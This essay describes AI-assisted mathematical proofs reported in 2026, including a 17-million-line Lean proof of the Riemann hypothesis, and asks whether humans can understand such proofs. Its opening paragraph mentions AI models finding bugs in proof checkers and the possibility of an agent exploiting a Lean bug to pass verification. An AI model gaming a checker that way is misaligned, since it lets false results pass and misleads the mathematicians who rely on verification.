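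The fourth question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that people therefore run a proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. He also wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

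### What people did with the proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

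About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers without it because of a sign error. Even where there is code, it may not cover the main result. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code checks only a corollary.

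The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from those where every solution breaks nearly all of them. This has consequences for more practical problems, such as splitting a group of people in two so that as many pairs of enemies as possible end up apart. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless every NP-hard problem of this kind has a fast solution.

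Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Her judgement is evidence against the view that language models only rearrange what people have written. It also means that an expert could follow enough of the construction to recognise it as new.

In another case, people improved a model's proof. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could do much better. They had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that the assumption is false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it in *Truly Subquadratic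 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published in October 2026, which lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. (The paper also refutes a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.)

The new exponent has no practical use. Going by the exponents alone, the new method would halve the number of steps only when the list reached about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The result matters because it removes a foundation that other researchers had built on, so they want to know which idea made the result possible. People can check a proof without understanding it, but it is hard to strengthen a proof without knowing which parts the result depends on.

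People also understood enough of a faster way to multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers, to prove for themselves that it works. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ operations for tables with *n* rows, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies the work by only seven, which lowers the exponent to about 2.81. Decades of further work lowered it to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, at which doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8, and outside researchers have since re-proved the result. In November, Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI had released a second AI-made proof, that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so their intuition was wrong and their methods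 were incomplete.

The main idea behind an AI-assisted result can also come from a person. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and number theorists look for solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at *x* = 129/100, which gives another solution, and repeating such constructions gives infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate infinite families like this one, and for this curve it is 1. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. AI improved the search, but mathematicians already understood the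 method.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about prime numbers. It uses the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. The hypothesis says that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this would limit how far the number of primes can be from the standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't exceed about 550,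 and he gave a similar limit for larger numbers.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge had tried to produce a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted by Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take 34 years.

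Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas OpenAI obtained most of its October results from a single prompt. By his own account, Alpöge began with an easier setting and then directed Claude towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

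The maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answers all four of Buzzard's questions. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was in Mathlib before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the Mathlib statement, and several checkers accepted every step.

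The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to how well people understand it. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom's version of the classification has 43.1 million lines. But it follows a proof that about a hundred mathematicians had written over several decades, and the work uncovered a problem in one of their published arguments. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that an Anthropic model formalised also follows a well-known account, from 1995. In both cases people had the ideas before the code was written, but for the Riemann hypothesis they must recover the ideas from the code.

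### Certainty without an explanation

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish between logical and intelligible proofs. A logical proof is a series of valid steps that a machine could check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. In the past the two usually went together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. They argue that a real solution needs both, so some of the answers AI has provided so far are not yet solutions.

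Their example is the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit, under the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI announced in September that it can, and released a written proof with a Lean version. Torres reports that three researchers later found that the two versions don't match, so the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

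Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He noted that the answer itself would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work. Mathematicians valued the problem for the ideas they expected to find while solving it.

Knowing that a result is true can still be useful without understanding why. Schoenfeld's limit on the error in counting primes used to depend on an unproved hypothesis, but it is now established, whether or not anyone understands Alpöge's proof. Many other theorems were conditional in the same way.

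The opposite failure, an argument that people can follow but that doesn't work, is more familiar. On the day Alpöge released his code, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written the proof without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to Torres, within about eight hours several people had found problems in it using AI models.

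Klowden and Tao write that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell" before they check the details. They look for a strategy, clues about which steps are difficult, and similarities to arguments that have worked before. If a proof has a clear strategy, someone can often fix a sign error without losing the main idea. Klowden and Tao expected AI trained only for formal correctness to produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give little insight.

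Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about a simpler set of fluid equations ranked first and had a readable paper. A new Navier–Stokes proof ranked second, with a clear general strategy but a paper that still needed work. The Riemann proof ranked last, though a first look suggested that it draws on much of modern number theory.

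People had put a lot of work into making such results readable. In September, Tao (2026) wrote that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking some earlier AI-assisted arguments about fluids, and that Buckmaster had explained the key ideas to him by phone. The main idea is short enough that a mathematician can remember it and think about where else it might work. The argument starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, rapid ripple. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the process repeats with a finer one.

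### When an explanation makes people worse

The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning, which requires a system to teach people what it has learned and measurably improve their performance. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested when such teaching improves people's performance and when it does harm.

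They used noughts and crosses and a second version of it, the Island Game, disguised so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. In the Island Game, players take turns claiming nine territories, which correspond to the squares of the noughts and crosses grid. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource.

A program learned rules for winning a game after being given the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one pair, so you win on your next turn. Without the idea of a pair, you would have to imagine every reply to every move. A pair is like one of Miller's chunks because it combines several facts about the board into one.

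Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in another 15. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, but only one group saw explanations based on the program's rules. Ai and colleagues defined the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who saw it minus the accuracy of people who learned without it, so a negative value means that people did worse with the explanation.

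They predicted that an explanation would help only if it fell within a "cognitive window", which has two limits. The first is on how many possible rules a learner has to consider. If a set of *n* rules uses *m* patterns and *p* concepts, and each rule has at most *j* conditions, the number of possible sets is roughly

*m*^*n* × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*)

With four patterns, three concepts and two conditions per rule, there are 108 possible single rules, 11,664 possible sets of two and more than a trillion possible sets of six. The second limit, which Ai and colleagues based on working memory, is on the effort of using the rules. They estimated this effort by counting the symbols a person would have to process. A rule that takes as much effort as working out the answer directly should not help.

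As predicted, people who studied rules within the window did significantly better than people who taught themselves, and people who studied rules outside it did significantly worse. The harmful rules were correct, so a true explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. Chess experts had earlier faced a milder version of the same problem when they struggled to understand the complicated decision trees that a program had learned for endgames. Another group of researchers limited each definition in its chess program to about seven rules, a number it took from Miller.

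These experiments used small games and short lessons, whereas mathematicians may study a proof for years. They can also add concepts that make a long argument fit within the window, as the idea of a pair did for the game. Understanding a proof probably consists largely of finding such concepts, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to do.

### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

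The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people can understand anything that has an explanation. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) goes roughly like this:

1. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, if it has enough time and memory.
2. Human brains are general-purpose in this sense, and every other mind is also a physical system that processes information.
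3. So other minds can have an advantage over ours only in speed and memory.
4. People can make up for both with notebooks and computers.

For Deutsch, to say that something has an explanation that people could never grasp is much like appealing to the supernatural.

The argument is weak where it moves from running a program to understanding it. A clerk with enough paper and time could apply Lean's rules to all 17 million lines and confirm the Riemann hypothesis without learning any number theory. Deutsch could reply that people also create explanations and will eventually create one for this proof. That is plausible, but it relies on a claim about human creativity that does not follow from the theory of computers.

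The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Rats can't understand some things that monkeys can, and he sees no reason why humans should be able to understand everything. His main example is consciousness. We learn about our experiences through introspection and about brains through our senses, but he thinks we can't learn how brains produce experiences in either way.

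Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't understand the questions that are closed to it, whereas people can understand the questions McGinn has in mind. This doesn't fully answer McGinn, since many people who understand Riemann's question can't follow Alpöge's proof. But the proof is only weeks old, so it is hardly evidence of permanent closure. No amount of failure would prove McGinn right, for the same reason that Chollet's argument from billions of brains fails.

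Part of the dispute depends on what counts as understanding. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that people can represent and use a theory without finding it intuitive. For example, physicists can calculate with quantum mechanics and teach it, although nobody can picture what it describes.

Practical limits matter even if Deutsch is right in principle. If a specialist needs a month to understand each of OpenAI's 372 groups of results, the October release alone would take one specialist 31 years. A few dozen specialists could finish it in a year, but they would fall behind if a similar release arrived every month. The share of mathematics that people understand could then shrink, even if no single theorem was beyond them. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also worry about pace. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*,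 they support formalising mathematics on a large scale, but think that doing it as quickly as possible would probably cause lasting damage.

Klowden and Tao wrote before most of these results, when they still thought deep conjectures were out of reach for an AI working alone. Even so, they asked how people should respond if AI came to match experts at everything. They prefer a comparison with Copernicus. People learned that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe, but they still care more about it than about other planets. In the same way, people can treat human intelligence as one kind among several and still value human understanding. Klowden and Tao reject three other answers: treating mathematics as the mere manipulation of symbols, insisting that human thought has some special quality no machine can share, and leaving all thinking to machines.

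Tao tried to put this into practice in October 2026, when *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) invited people to use AI to explore a recent argument about the zeros of functions related to zeta through an older, better-understood problem. He wanted AI to add to human understanding rather than replace it. OpenAI has also promised to fund workshops on understanding major results that AI has produced. Michie's standard suggests judging such efforts by whether people who study the explanations become able to prove things they could not prove before.
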